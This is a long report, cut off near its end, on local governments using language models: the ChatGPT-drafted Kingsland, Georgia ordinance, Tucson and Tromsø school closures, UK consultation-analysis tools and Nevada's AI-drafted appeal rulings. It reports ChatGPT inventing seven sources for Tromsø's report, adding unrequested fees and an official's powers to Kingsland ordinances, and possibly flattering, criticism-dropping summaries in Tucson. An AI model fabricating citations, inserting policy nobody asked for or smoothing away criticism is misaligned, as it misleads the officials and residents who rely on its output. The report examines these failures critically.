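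Only 0.5 per cent of the answers named a law that did not exist. The usual fault was a false summary of a real act or a reference to a section it does not contain. One model, asked about a defendant who flees before trial in Sydney, cited a real provision about prisoners contesting the loss of their parole. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling LLMs for Legal Reasoning* (2025) found a similar pattern in 30 faulty recitations of Chinese national law by the model DeepSeek-R1. The model attributed the content of one article to another in 73 per cent of them, made the article up in 17 per cent, left something out in 7 per cent and gave a superseded version in 3 per cent. An official who checks only that a cited act exists would therefore miss most such errors.

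Repeating a question can help somewhat in spotting wrong answers. Curran and colleagues asked each question ten times and found that answers repeated word for word were less likely to be wrong. But the method has limits, since ten answers about vouchers in New York were identical and wrong.

### Reading the code instead of remembering it

Models do much better when they are given the text. *The Costs of Housing Regulation* (Bartik, Gupta and Milo, 2026) used language models to extract rules from roughly 6,000 American zoning codes, covering 63 per cent of the population living in municipalities. The models were 96 per cent accurate on yes-or-no questions when checked against human classifications. On numerical questions, the correlation between their answers and the human figures was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

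The method relies on retrieval. *Measuring Housing Regulations at Scale*, published in Gupta's newsletter, Arpitrage, also reports a correlation of 0.92 for minimum lot sizes in a validation sample. Xu's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Large Language Models and Quantifying the Regulatory Expenses of Affordable Housing*, reports 85 to 95 per cent accuracy with complex requirements in Californian codes. These are strong results on real local law, and they count against any general claim that language models can't handle a small town's rules.

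These results are less reassuring for a single hearing than for a national survey, where errors can average out over thousands of towns. If a permit depended on ten yes-or-no provisions, and a model had an independent 96 per cent chance of reading each correctly, it would get all ten right about two times in three. A model could also correlate perfectly with the true minimum lot sizes and still give every applicant the wrong number, for example by doubling them all.

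Accuracy also depends on the form of the question. *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (October 2026) tests 12 models on Hong Kong's fire safety code. The commercial models got 80 to 90 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right. When the models wrote their own answers, human experts rated their accuracy at around 50 to 70 per cent and found major problems in most responses. Letting the models reason at length before answering made no significant difference. Architects and board members seldom face multiple-choice questions, so the results for written answers are closer to what a hearing would need.

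### Which errors better tools can reach

Some errors arise because the rule is not online in a form that software can use. *Freeing the Law with LOCUS* (Peskoff, Barrow and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing legal collections largely omit local ordinances, and that none of the 162 tasks in LegalBench, a well-known test of legal reasoning, involves one. The codes are public, but commercial companies host many of them on sites made for reading one page at a time, and no central registry lists which company hosts which town's code. The researchers had to work around download limits and blocks on automated visitors, and distinguish between towns with the same name.

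Researchers collected 9,239 city and county codes, about 7 million pages, and converted them into machine-readable text for about $2,100, or roughly $0.30 per 1,000 pages. For most published codes, gathering the text is therefore now a bigger obstacle than processing it. Better retrieval can remove much of this error, but it can't supply a rule that a town keeps only on paper.

Even with the text of local rules, an AI tool must identify which rules apply. A state statute may override a city ordinance, and a county's rules may not apply inside city limits. Peskoff and colleagues leave that problem to later work. They also observe that counties in the northeastern United States tend to do less zoning, because towns there have kept more control over land. A system that retrieved the county code for the garage in Revere would therefore probably have the wrong document. Zoning rules also differ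 by district. *Zoning in American Cities* (2025), which used AI to compare municipal codes, had to assume that each code applied to the whole municipality because it could not tell when some rules covered only part of it. The list of districts can also be incomplete. One was missing from an ordinance that Kingsland, Georgia, drafted with ChatGPT.

Models misread text less often than they used to, but they still do so when given the right passage. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test of retrieval on Canadian case law, includes an answer that changed "must do so if requested" to "must do so". Such a change could make a resident appear to have broken a duty that never arose. Of the errors flagged in the analysis, 12 per cent were misapplications of the law and 4 per cent were shifts of this kind, between strict and permissive rules. About 60 per cent were grading mistakes, in which a second model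 had unfairly marked down the answers. A city that used one model to check another would have to expect both missed errors and false alarms.

Retrieval can correct outdated law only if the collection is current, and the Massachusetts legislature's page was out of date. *Zoning in American Cities* warns that there may be a similar delay between when a city adopts an ordinance and when it appears in Municode, the largest repository of American municipal codes. Accuracy scores can conceal this problem. If a model and a human checker both use the same superseded text, their answers will agree, and the test will count the model's answer as correct.

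None of these tools can draw on unrecorded facts, like the runoff in Revere, though what goes unrecorded changes over time. The 4,000 questions that Gao and colleagues drew from Reddit concern local events and shared concerns that neighbours might once have discussed only with each other. They acknowledge that rural counties and people who don't speak English are underrepresented. Their test, like the others, marks models against written answers, so a model could score 100 per cent without access to any unrecorded facts.

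## Kingsland, Georgia: a city ordinance drafted by ChatGPT

Language models can read a small town's zoning code fairly accurately when someone supplies it. The city manager of Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people in south-east Georgia, asked ChatGPT to write an ordinance on data centres without giving it the zoning code. The council adopted the ordinance in March 2026 and rescinded it in May, after learning that the city had skipped a public hearing.

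The fullest account is Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026). Its reporter, Steven Hsieh, sent more than 150 public records requests to over 120 local governments, asking for chatbot sessions that officials had used to make laws. Some governments refused, and a handful sent screenshots. Kingsland's manager, Lee Spell, provided all 1,974 sessions from his free ChatGPT account, dating from November 2023 to September 2026.

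The logs record what Spell asked, what ChatGPT produced and how quickly he replied, but not what he or his colleagues read, discussed or corrected elsewhere. Kingsland may also be unusual, since most of the governments Hsieh approached produced nothing comparable. But DeKalb County's draft rules and Kingsland's code are public, so anyone can check part of this account without the logs.

### Eleven weeks from prompt to vote

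Late in 2025, Spell "started hearing some chatter" about a possible data centre. Kingsland had no standards for data centres, so he found rules that officials had proposed in DeKalb County, which includes about a tenth of Atlanta. On 23 December he gave ChatGPT the text with the instruction "Rewrite this as a new ordinance for the City of Kingsland, Georgia." ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute.

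The council passed Ordinance 2026-03 on 9 March by three votes to none, with one member absent. Before the vote, a member called it "really good work" and admitted they did not know who had put it together. Spell had submitted it, but Transformer found that ChatGPT had written and edited most of it.

Spell had practical reasons to use ChatGPT. According to Transformer, he often does work that would otherwise go to an in-house lawyer, a grant writer or a communications officer. *LLMs in Municipal Practice* (2026), a paper for city attorneys in Texas, cites reports of up to 40 per cent time savings in preliminary drafting, though it assumes a person reviews the result. Elsewhere in Georgia, two Fulton County commissioners clashed in September 2026 over agenda items that one of them said AI had wholly or partly drafted, according to WSB-TV's *Use of AI in legislation puts county commission at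 odds* (2026).

### What DeKalb's text brought with it

The table compares DeKalb County's draft *An Ordinance to Amend Chapter 27, Article 4 and Article 9* (2 December 2025) with the Kingsland provisions that Tom's Hardware's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* describes. Spell may have pasted in a slightly different version of DeKalb's draft, so the last column is an inference from the two texts.

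| Subject | DeKalb's draft | Kingsland's ordinance | Origin and fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size classes | Minor, medium, major and campus, divided at 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 sq ft | The same | Copied |
| Sites of 100,000 sq ft or more | Light or Heavy Industrial districts, with a special land use permit | The same | Copied, but Kingsland has no Heavy Industrial district |
| Small centres attached to offices | Office-Institutional district, under 2,000 sq ft | Office or institutional zones | Adapted, but Kingsland has no such district |
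| Distance from residential land | 500 ft, or 300 ft beside a major road | 500 ft, or 300 ft across an interstate or highway | Copied |
| Cooling | Closed loop, no evaporative cooling | The same, but the city manager may approve an alternative | Rule copied, exception added, and at odds with Kingsland's usual practice |
| Noise at the property line | 65 decibels by day, 55 by night | The same limits, with day defined as 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. | Limits copied, hours added |
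| Generator tests | 10 hours a month, 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. | 8 hours a month, 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. | Changed |

Transformer credits ChatGPT with the standards for water and noise, but DeKalb's draft already had the main requirements, and ChatGPT contributed mostly wording and detail. Some other additions suited a Georgia city well enough. News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026) lists water permits from the state's Environmental Protection Division and plans for building in phases, neither of which is in DeKalb's December draft. The text also filled a gap, because the factors for special uses in the City of Kingsland's *Enforcement, Permits, Penalties and Fees* include traffic, parking, signs and lighting, but not water or electricity.

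The mistakes came where the ordinance depended on other parts of the city's law. The City of Kingsland's *Establishment of Districts*, an online copy of the zoning code, lists 21 districts, including Light Industrial and General Industrial. A reader could reasonably take the ordinance's "Heavy Industrial" to mean General Industrial. Taken literally, though, the ordinance would have allowed the largest data centres on Light Industrial land but not on General Industrial land. DeKalb's "special land use permit" is nearly equivalent to Kingsland's special use permit, but an applicant might still have asked whether the city's procedure for special use permits applied to it.

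The cooling exception mattered more. The manager could approve an alternative to closed-loop cooling if an engineer certified that it would save as much water. Tom's Hardware notes that Kingsland usually gives that sort of power to its Planning Commission or council. In DeKalb's draft, the cooling rule has no exception, and the elected commissioners decide whether to relax the distance requirements as part of a special permit. Kingsland's change could therefore have let an official decide a contested question about one site's water without a public meeting. Published accounts don't establish whether Spell asked for this power or ChatGPT suggested it.

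Copying another government's ordinance is a sensible way to start, because a small city benefits from the work of a larger one's planning staff. But the city gets the wording without the studies and arguments behind it, and DeKalb's officials were still revising their rules. WABE's *DeKalb Commission denies data center regulations* reports that a June 2026 version raised the distance from residential land from 500 to 750 feet, and that the county commission rejected the regulations. By then, Kingsland had adopted and abandoned a version of rules that DeKalb never put into force.

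### The missing hearing

Eleven days after the council's vote, businessman Kirk Tovey applied to rezone nearly 700 acres beside a motorway for an industrial park that could include data centres. The ordinance's adoption was a bigger problem than the missing Heavy Industrial district, which would not have affected Tovey because he asked for Light Industrial zoning, a district Kingsland does have.

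Georgia law requires a public hearing before a zoning decision. In April, Emily Floore of the environmental group St. Marys Riverkeeper told Spell that the council had not held one. Later that day, Spell asked ChatGPT for help with a follow-up email to her, according to Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026), whose title quotes his prompt.

Spell told Transformer that the city may not have needed a hearing because the ordinance did not explicitly amend the zoning code. That argument looks weak, because Kingsland's code counts adopting a zoning ordinance as a zoning decision, separately from amending the code's text, and this ordinance specified which districts could contain data centres. The city's public notice apologised for an "unintentional procedural oversight" but maintained that the city had properly advertised the ordinance. Advertising the ordinance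 did not give residents the chance to speak before the vote, as a hearing would have.

Some of the points they might have made appeared in a letter about Tovey's application. The Current's *Florida businessman suspends data center plans in Camden County* (2026) reports that Captain William Dull, commander of the nearby Kings Bay submarine base, asked the city to wait because he was worried about the aquifers, the cost and stability of the electricity supply, and further strain in an area where dredging already affected the base's operations. Kingsland's ordinance covered some of these concerns by requiring information on water and power. DeKalb's draft was unlikely to mention a submarine base because DeKalb is inland.

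Tovey withdrew his application on 4 May, hours before the planning board was due to consider it. The city proposed suspending the ordinance for 90 days, but on 11 May the council voted 4–0 to rescind it and stopped accepting data centre applications for a year. Spell had also used ChatGPT to draft his public apology and asked it, "does this look AI created?"

The council was making a rule, not deciding one person's case, so the ordinance resembles the forty per cent increase in the two Denver tax disputes. State law required the hearing, not an individual's constitutional right to be heard. A bad rule can still do damage in later cases, because a board considering one site would have to apply it even if its members could see that it didn't fit. But a council can withdraw a rule before the rule determines the outcome of such a case. Kingsland's council rescinded its ordinance a week after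 Tovey dropped his request, which never came to a vote.

### Fees in the water ordinance

Another ordinance shows how a model can add policy that nobody asked for. In October 2025, Spell asked ChatGPT in one sentence for an ordinance on backflow, which is water running from a customer's pipes back into the public supply. ChatGPT offered a fully formatted version, then a resolution setting fees, then a guide for staff and customers. Spell answered "yes" each time. The exchange took three minutes, according to *El pueblo de EEUU al que gobierna ChatGPT*, a column in the Uruguayan newspaper El País. The council approved the package almost unchanged two weeks later.

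Brian Gaddy, the city's water superintendent, said he had read the ordinance before it went to the council. But when Hsieh asked him about a $50 inspection fee, he did not recognise it. He also said a $25 annual charge for registering each device was a mistake and should have been a one-time fee.

When Hsieh showed Spell evidence that whole ordinances had come from ChatGPT, Spell replied, "It may look that way, but every single ordinance does get human review." Gaddy's account partly supports him, because Gaddy, the person best placed to spot the wrong charge, had read the text. But Gaddy identified the error only when someone asked him about that fee. A city could require the responsible official to confirm each amount, deadline and grant of power separately. This would take longer than a general read-through but would be much harder to do inattentively.

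Mila Gascó-Hernández, who studies local governments' use of AI at the University at Albany, told Transformer that some officials adopt what a chatbot produces without "reading it, reviewing it, adapting it to their local context." She was describing a wider pattern, not a measured rate or an audit of Kingsland. People in Kingsland did read at least some of the drafts. They did less well at adapting them, which required comparing each draft with the city's code and with what its departments intended.

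### What a stronger model might have prevented

Spell used a free account, which limits the choice of models. Whether a better model would have helped depends on the problem in question: the mistaken districts, the inattentive reading or the missing hearing.

The district names were the easiest to get right. ChatGPT had DeKalb's text and the city's name, but the published prompt did not include Kingsland's code. If Spell had pasted in the list of 21 districts and asked for a comparison, even the model he was using would probably have flagged that Heavy Industrial was missing. A stronger model with web search might have found the list unprompted or requested it. Someone at the city would still have needed to confirm that General Industrial was the right substitute and that the online copy of the code was current.

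Better drafting would also have left fewer mistakes for readers to catch, but it would not have made them read more carefully. The city had ample local knowledge. Spell had managed Kingsland since 2014, and in October 2025 the city had honoured him for 40 years of public service. People may also check a machine's work less closely as it becomes more reliable. But the council member who praised the ordinance did not know who had written it, and so was probably trusting the city's staff. A note saying that ChatGPT had adapted the text from another county would have given the council an obvious reason to ask which parts had changed.

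A capable model might have warned Spell that Georgia requires a hearing. The warning could well have worked, since he seems to have learned of the omission only when Floore raised it. But officials would still have had to schedule the hearing, and Spell disputed that the city needed one. Doubts about whether a law was passed properly can arise however it was drafted. GPB's *Jones County rescinds zoning ordinances around data centers due legal issues* (2025) reports that Jones County, Georgia, rescinded its own data centre ordinances in November 2025 over concerns that it might not have passed them legally. A model also could not have replaced what residents or the base commander would have said at a hearing.

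A model can look up a district's name, but the city has to choose the amount of a new water fee, and the most a better model could have done was ask Spell what he wanted. El País's columnist argues that setting a fee, a distance or an official's powers is a political decision that someone in government should be able to explain. Spell could not always do so. A separate ordinance required tiny homes to stand at least 500 feet from existing single-family subdivisions, and he couldn't remember whether he or ChatGPT had chosen the distance. When Hsieh asked him the reason for a decision in a resolution that suspended apartment building, he said Hsieh would have to ask GPT. ChatGPT could supply a reason after the vote, but the council would not have considered it when it decided.

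## Tucson and Tromsø: residents' views and evidence in school closures

Officials in Tucson, Arizona, and Tromsø, in northern Norway, asked for residents' views before deciding which schools to close, unlike Kingsland's council, which adopted its data centre rules without hearing from residents. Tucson's consultant used ChatGPT to condense residents' comments, and Tromsø's staff used it to help write the evidence that residents were commenting on.

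A school closure falls between the two kinds of decision in the Denver tax cases. It affects a whole district, but the case for closing a particular school depends on its building, roads and pupils. Officials therefore need the views of many residents as well as facts about the school that a few of them know.

### Four sessions in Tucson

The Tucson Unified School District began planning closures in April 2026 because enrolment was falling. AZ Luminaria's *TUSD examines school closure plan, lays out 7 month proposal* (2026) describes a timetable that would bring a plan to the governing board in December. The board voted three to two for a programme of public engagement. According to the Arizona Daily Star, the two opponents, Sadie Shaw and Jennifer Eckstrom, thought the programme lacked community representation and was moving too fast. AZ Luminaria reported that board members also found the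 purpose of the September meetings unclear. The meetings were supposed to gather opinions and explain why schools had to close, which may have discouraged people from arguing that closures were unnecessary.

The district paid a consultant, Bill de la Cruz, $75,000 to advise it and collect feedback. He led three sessions in person and one online, where he presented the district's data and then asked participants about concerns and opportunities. The district proposed closing seven schools. On 27 October de la Cruz told the board that residents had five main concerns: the quality of teaching, school safety and culture, specialised programmes such as special education, transport, and support services such as counselling. Eckstrom replied that the presentation seemed to contain only positive feedback, and asked for "more data of what was actually said."

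At a later meeting, the board's clerk read out a local education advocate's question about whether the district was using ChatGPT to decide which schools to close. The Arizona Daily Star reports that the audience laughed, then gasped when Shaw said the consultant had told her his company used ChatGPT to synthesise the comments.

Shaw worried that the synthesis had left out criticism. She had attended every meeting and taken notes. When she reviewed them after the third meeting, she found many repeated points and easily pulled out the information, so she argued that a person could have done the work. She did not claim that her notes contradicted the consultant's summary.

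De la Cruz said that AI had helped manage a large volume of written feedback, find recurring topics, compare sessions and draft preliminary summaries, but had not replaced professional judgment. The board's president, Ravi Shah, called this an appropriate use because hundreds of people had come, more than he had expected. The superintendent also supported this use.

The Star's account doesn't mention anyone comparing the summary with the original comments, so Eckstrom's complaint remains untested. The five headings could be accurate and still hide criticism. "Transport" could cover both a parent who likes the school bus and one who thinks the closure would put a six-year-old on a dangerous road. A simple test would have been to check whether each criticism in Shaw's notebook appeared in the written comments and in the summary.

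If the summary did leave out criticism, ChatGPT was not necessarily responsible. The Star points to chatbots' well-documented tendency to be too agreeable, but the consultant also chose the questions and edited the result. The summary's effect on the decision was still unknown, because the board had scheduled its vote on the closures for 8 December 2026. The earliest changes would take effect in the 2027–28 school year.

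### Seven invented sources in Tromsø

In Tromsø, the problem was the evidence given to residents. The municipality was short of money, and its council had decided in 2021 that it wanted fewer, larger schools. On 18 February 2025 the administration published a proposal to close eight schools, along with a supporting report, the "knowledge base". In the proposal, *Strukturdokument* (2025), the municipality counted 35 schools and claimed to have drawn on research, the experience of other municipalities and extensive analyses of local conditions.

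Staff at the University of Tromsø were writing a response on behalf of the teacher-training programme when they looked up the references and discovered that some of the research did not exist. They alerted journalists, and the administration learned of the problem on 27 March.

According to a newspaper count reproduced by the AI Incident Database, only seven of the 18 listed sources could be traced. PwC's *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune* (2025), a review the municipality commissioned from PwC's law firm, lists seven sources that ChatGPT had invented. The two counts are compatible because a real source can be untraceable if its reference contains errors. One of the invented sources was a 2018 book on quality in schools attributed to Thomas Nordahl and others. Nordahl told the newspaper VG that he suspected the municipality had used ChatGPT or a similar tool without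 checking the result.

According to PwC, staff had asked ChatGPT to summarise an existing text on school size and then asked it for sources. This made invented sources more likely, because the model had to supply titles to fit claims already written. A researcher would normally find the studies first and then write what they support. In Digi.no's *Inga Strümke mener folk bruker kunstig intelligens feil*, the researcher Inga Strümke says that language models are made to write good sentences, not to investigate reality.

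The error was easy to catch and, as in Gothenburg, the organisation published despite a warning. Somebody had added a comment to the working document asking whether AI had generated the sources, but nobody was responsible for following it up. The working group started checking the reference list but didn't finish, partly because its deadline moved forward by two days. Senior managers received the documents on a Friday, and the group presented them to the heads of the municipality's units the following Monday. The municipality had a policy telling staff never to trust AI text without checking it, but had given no training in it.

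During the public consultation, outsiders found the problem that internal checks had missed. They had several weeks to examine the sources before the council voted, but a person facing an individual decision may not have that time when an official relies on an invented ruling.

### Did the invented research affect the proposal?

The municipality stopped the consultation and withdrew the case. Kari Henriksen, the director responsible for education, resigned, saying leaders must take responsibility for errors in their area, according to Digi.no's *Kommunetopp må gå av etter KI-skandale i Tromsø*. The municipal director left in the autumn, by which time there were also new whistleblower complaints and a scandal over unlawful purchasing.

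PwC concluded that the invented sources had not affected the proposal's conclusion. The sources appeared in a chapter on the relationship between school size and quality, a question the council had already settled in 2021 by choosing fewer and larger schools. That decision explains the proposal's general direction, but not why the administration chose those eight schools. PwC found it unclear what had determined the proposed structure. The project had spent a great deal of time on a matrix for assessing every school, including traffic, Sami interests and local community interests, but did not use it for the final assessments.

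PwC also relied on interviews and documents that it did not independently verify. *Skolen min* (Giske, Skog and colleagues, 2026) gives a more critical account. It is a journalism prize entry by journalists at the local newspaper iTromsø, so it presents their findings favourably. They had noticed repetition, smooth consultant-like language and a lack of local analysis in the report. After months of appeals, the state's representative in the county ruled that freedom of information law covers chat logs, and the municipality released several hundred pages.

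The newspaper reported from the logs that staff had asked ChatGPT which schools could close and that the project leader had told it not to quality-check text and sources. Giske and colleagues say in one place that ChatGPT generated the whole report and in another that it generated part of it. The municipal director had maintained that people wrote it with AI as an aid. The staff's question doesn't prove that the administration followed ChatGPT's answer, but it makes PwC's conclusion harder to accept without comparing that answer with the final list.

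The journalists also used language models, building a retrieval system that searched thousands of pages of municipal documents and gave references for its answers. It helped them work out the cost per pupil at each school from budgets and enrolment figures that nobody had combined before. They say the municipality then copied the figures into its own report. They also used an AI coding tool to make a map showing that some pupils' journeys could exceed the limits of 45 minutes each way for primary pupils and 60 for older ones. The journalists had obtained the documents from the municipality, so it could have done the same analysis. The report's lack of local content therefore had more to do with how staff used ChatGPT than with what a language model can do with local records.

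### Testing summaries against human readers

Nobody measured the accuracy of Tucson's summary, but the British government has tested tools that do a similar job. It runs about 600 public consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI developed Consult, which uses language models to propose a list of themes for each question and then assign themes to every response. Officials can edit the list before Consult assigns the themes. In the tests, reviewers saw each response with the themes Consult had assigned and changed any they disagreed with.

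The main measure is an F1 score, which compares two lists of themes for the same response:

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

Precision is the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted, and recall is the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found. If a reviewer assigns themes A and C and Consult assigns only A, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. A perfect match scores 1. The evaluators averaged the scores over all the responses for which they could calculate one.

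Consult's first live test, in Scotland, was on the regulation of non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Computer Weekly reports that it covered more than 2,000 responses to six questions. In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) found an average F1 of 0.76, and reviewers left 60 per cent of responses unchanged. They reported little effect on the ranking of themes, but the top two themes changed places in their example question. Consult counted 318 responses for one and 277 for the other, while the reviewers counted 250 and 329.

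*Consult Evaluation* (Incubator for AI, 2025) reports a much larger test, using a consultation on disability benefits. In it, 125 reviewers checked 87,738 responses across 17 questions. Consult's F1 score against a single reviewer was 0.816, and reviewers left 73 per cent of its answers unchanged. When two reviewers checked the same responses, their F1 score against each other was only 0.710, and they agreed exactly on 65 per cent. The Incubator concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process.

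That comparison favours Consult because both reviewers started from its answer. If two reviewers independently leave the answer alone 80 per cent of the time and never make the same change, each will agree with Consult in 80 per cent of cases, but they will agree with each other in only 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8). The gap would appear even if every change were an improvement. In a fairer comparison, people would code the responses without seeing Consult's answer.

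Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) did this with a similar tool, developed with the Alan Turing Institute:

| Test | Did reviewers see the tool's answer? | Average F1 for assigning themes |
|---|---|---|
| Consult, Scotland | Yes | 0.76 |
| Consult, disability benefits | Yes | 0.816 |
| CAT, earlier human-coded data | No | 0.75 |
| CAT, live consultations | Yes | 0.93 |

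CAT also found about 75 per cent of the themes that people had identified independently, and 90 per cent of those on the final lists when people had started from its suggestions. The blind and live tests used different questions, so seeing the suggestions may not explain the whole difference. A score of 0.75 is respectable for a task on which people often disagree, and the department found that CAT generally agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, or better.

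### What the tools tended to miss

Consult missed themes more often than it added unwarranted ones. In the test on disability benefits, reviewers added 19,047 themes to its answers and removed 6,498. In Scotland, Consult used the label "Other", for a relevant point that fitted none of the listed themes, 47 times, while reviewers used it 793 times. Some of the reviewers' uses were mistakes or recorded general disapproval, and most of the missing themes had been on Consult's longer initial list. But in about a third of the cases where a reviewer added "Other", they also removed "No reason given". Without the reviewers' corrections, the results would have listed some people who gave a reason as having given none.

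The larger test found fewer points outside the list of themes. Reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.5 per cent of the 70,738 responses in the main phase, and the Incubator reasonably concluded that the list had missed no common theme. Still, about 3,200 responses raised something else. The test of rankings also excluded any theme that appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of the responses to a question. For a question with 5,000 responses, that could leave out a point made by 249 people.

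In the tests, reviewers changed 27.0 per cent of Consult's answers for people who reported a disability and 27.6 per cent for those who did not. This is good evidence that the tool was not systematically worse at classifying disabled people's comments. The comparison doesn't measure whether the tool kept unusual views, since a person in either group can make a point that nobody else makes.

Consult may also separate a topic from the speaker's attitude to it. In the version described in *Consult*, published by the UK's technology department (DSIT), the program rewrites themes that signal agreement or disagreement as neutral ones. That makes sense for counting topics, but a board that sees only the topics could get the same impression as Eckstrom. Whoever presents the results would also have to report support and opposition.

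### A common theme and a decisive fact

A count of themes shows how many people raised a subject. A hearing also has to establish whether a particular claim is true and whether it matters under the applicable rules. Only one family reported the runoff in Revere, but it might have been the most important evidence about that piece of land. A summary of hundreds of comments could have counted it as one instance of "environmental concerns" or left it out.

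According to Tromsø kommune's *Innspill folkemøter ny barnehage- og skolestruktur 2024* (2024), the municipality held a public meeting for each of its areas in September 2024, before drafting specific proposals, so that residents could have a real say. A resident at such a meeting might know something about a school's capacity, which was among the criteria that the administration later weighted most heavily. Suppose that a school has 200 pupils and an official capacity of 400, so it looks half empty and a candidate for closure. If 200 of those places are in rooms that can't be used for teaching, the school is actually full. One resident who knows the building could therefore do more to change the result than a hundred who repeat the official figure.

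A summary can even classify such a comment correctly and still omit the detail the council needs. A parent might calculate that a closure would give a child a 50-minute journey to primary school, when the limit was 45 minutes. The proposal would then need a different route or school for that child. "Longer journeys to school" would be an accurate theme, and a reviewer would have no reason to change it. The summary would get a perfect F1 score without mentioning the 50 minutes.

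Frequency can mislead in the other direction too. Tromsø kommune (2025) published emails it had received. One praised a school's outdoor teaching and complained that nobody had listened to the children. Another, from a parent at Lunheim school, said that many children stayed in its after-school programme for all four years. If hundreds of parents praise their schools in similar terms, that shows how strongly people feel, and elected politicians may properly take it into account, but it doesn't help much in deciding which school to keep. The number of such comments also depends on who attends or writes, and on whether someone organises a campaign.

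Many rare comments are irrelevant or wrong, and a summary cannot include all of them. Deciding which ones matter requires the criteria for the decision as well as the comments. ChatGPT could make a useful first attempt if it had both. But de la Cruz described part of his use of it as asking for recurring topics, and that request favors repeated points over rare ones.

### People skim too

Defenders of these tools can fairly reply that human readers lose the same facts. The Department for Transport's guidance recommends that analysts read 100 to 200 responses to list the themes, and in large consultations analysts sometimes study only a sample. A random sample of 100 from 5,000 responses has a better than 99 per cent chance of including a theme that 5 per cent of people mention, but only a 2 per cent chance of including any particular response. CAT processes every response and looks for rare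 themes, which the department calls "golden insights", so it could find a comment that a human team would not have read.

People also checked the tools' output quickly. The median time to review a response was 23 seconds in Scotland and 19 seconds in the test on disability benefits, though reviewers spent longer on long responses. That may be enough time to decide whether a comment concerns transport, but not to check whether a bus takes 50 minutes. The Scottish health minister, Jenni Minto, said in a UK government press release that the tool let officials move more quickly to the policy questions and the detail of the evidence, but that benefit depends on officials using the time they save to examine the detail.

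The reply is strongest for consultations with tens of thousands of responses, where the realistic alternative is a sample or a long delay. It is weaker for Tucson, which held four sessions with hundreds of participants. Shaw had listened to all four sessions, and five board members could have divided up the written comments. Her notes might also have omitted a unique fact, especially since she was struck by how much people repeated themselves. But she could still have remembered it if a colleague later asked about a particular school.

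Besides using the software to count themes, a district could have a model list every specific, checkable claim about each school, with the original words and a link to the full comment. Officials could then compare the claims with the criteria for closure and publish their answers before the vote. This would probably produce many false alarms, and the tests of Consult and CAT don't show how many important claims a model would miss. Someone would also have to check the claims, because a model can extract a remark that a school's official capacity is too high but can't establish from the remark alone whether it is true.

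## Nevada: unemployment appeals drafted by AI for a human referee

An unemployment appeal often depends on how a person lost their job. In 2024, Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) ordered a Google-based system that would read the transcripts of its appeal hearings and draft the rulings. A draft takes effect only if the appeals referee, the state employee who held the hearing, approves it. The referee has heard the personal facts that a chatbot would normally lack, so this is better than giving ChatGPT a file and accepting its answer. But the referee still has to notice when the draft gets those facts wrong.

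### From the hearing to the draft

Referees hold the hearings on Zoom, where both sides give evidence and answer questions. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the AI system receives a transcript, compares it with earlier cases and with state and federal law, and recommends a decision. Fordham IPLJ (2024), a law journal, describes a design in which Google's software retrieves information from DETR's database. Gizmodo reported when the plan became public that the draft can propose approving, denying or modifying a claim. The referee checks the findings and the cited law before issuing the ruling. Without the system, the referee has to go back through the evidence, find the right provisions and write the decision from scratch.

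Published costs vary. The August 2024 contract list of the Nevada Board of Examiners (2024), which approves state contracts, shows $1,025,750 in federal money for the reseller Carahsoft to provide "a solution to streamline the appeals process", under a contract ending in July 2025. Fordham IPLJ put the cost at roughly $1.38 million. By March 2026 the total price was $2.6 million, of which the agency had spent about $1.1 million, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*.

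Officials promised large time savings, but their figures measure different things. The earliest figures appear in American City and County's *Nevada has a large backlog of unemployment benefits appeals* (2024), and others appear in Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the agency's award entry.

| Source | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| American City and County, September 2024 | Up to 3 hours | As little as 5 minutes |
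| Route Fifty, May 2025 | 15 minutes to a day | 2 minutes to draft, 3 to 5 to check |
| Nevada DETR, 2025 | Days or weeks | Minutes to prepare for final review; response time cut by up to 75% |
| The Nevada Independent, March 2026 | 10 minutes to several hours | 5 minutes to draft, 10 to 30 to check |

Cutting the time from three hours to five minutes would be a 97 per cent reduction, well above the 75 per cent that DETR claimed in its award entry. The March 2026 figures are the most useful because they include a more realistic time for checking. On those figures, a ruling that takes three hours to write would take 15 to 35 minutes with the system. But a simple ruling that takes ten minutes to write would take at least as long to check. State senator Skip Daly doubted the promised efficiency for this reason.

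### Results announced before the launch

In May 2025 Carl Stanfield, DETR's chief information officer, described the system as if it were already in use. He said the appeals backlog, which had once exceeded 40,000 cases, was "pretty much caught up now". In its award entry that year, the agency claimed faster decisions and a significant improvement in consistency, but did not give the number of cases, a comparison group or an error rate. It also cited timeliness benchmarks from the Department of Justice, although the Department of Labor oversees state unemployment insurance.

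In March 2026, however, The Nevada Independent reported that DETR planned to start using the system "in the coming weeks." The agency had been testing it on old appeals, and disappointing accuracy had delayed the launch. DETR's director, Christopher Sewell, said teaching the AI to make accurate rulings was "taking a lot longer than we thought."

These accounts are hard to reconcile. Stanfield may have been describing a trial, or a process the agency expected to have running soon. Either way, the backlog had subsided before the general launch, so routine use of the system can't explain the improvement. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in The Nevada Independent by the human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll, treats the system as launched but gives no results from live cases. As of early October 2026, DETR seems not to have published how many rulings began as AI drafts or how often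 referees changed them.

### What 90 per cent accuracy would mean

The contract required 90 per cent of the system's decisions to be correct, as judged by state workers. In testing, the system sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the documents in an appeal. Sewell said the agency had fixed both problems.

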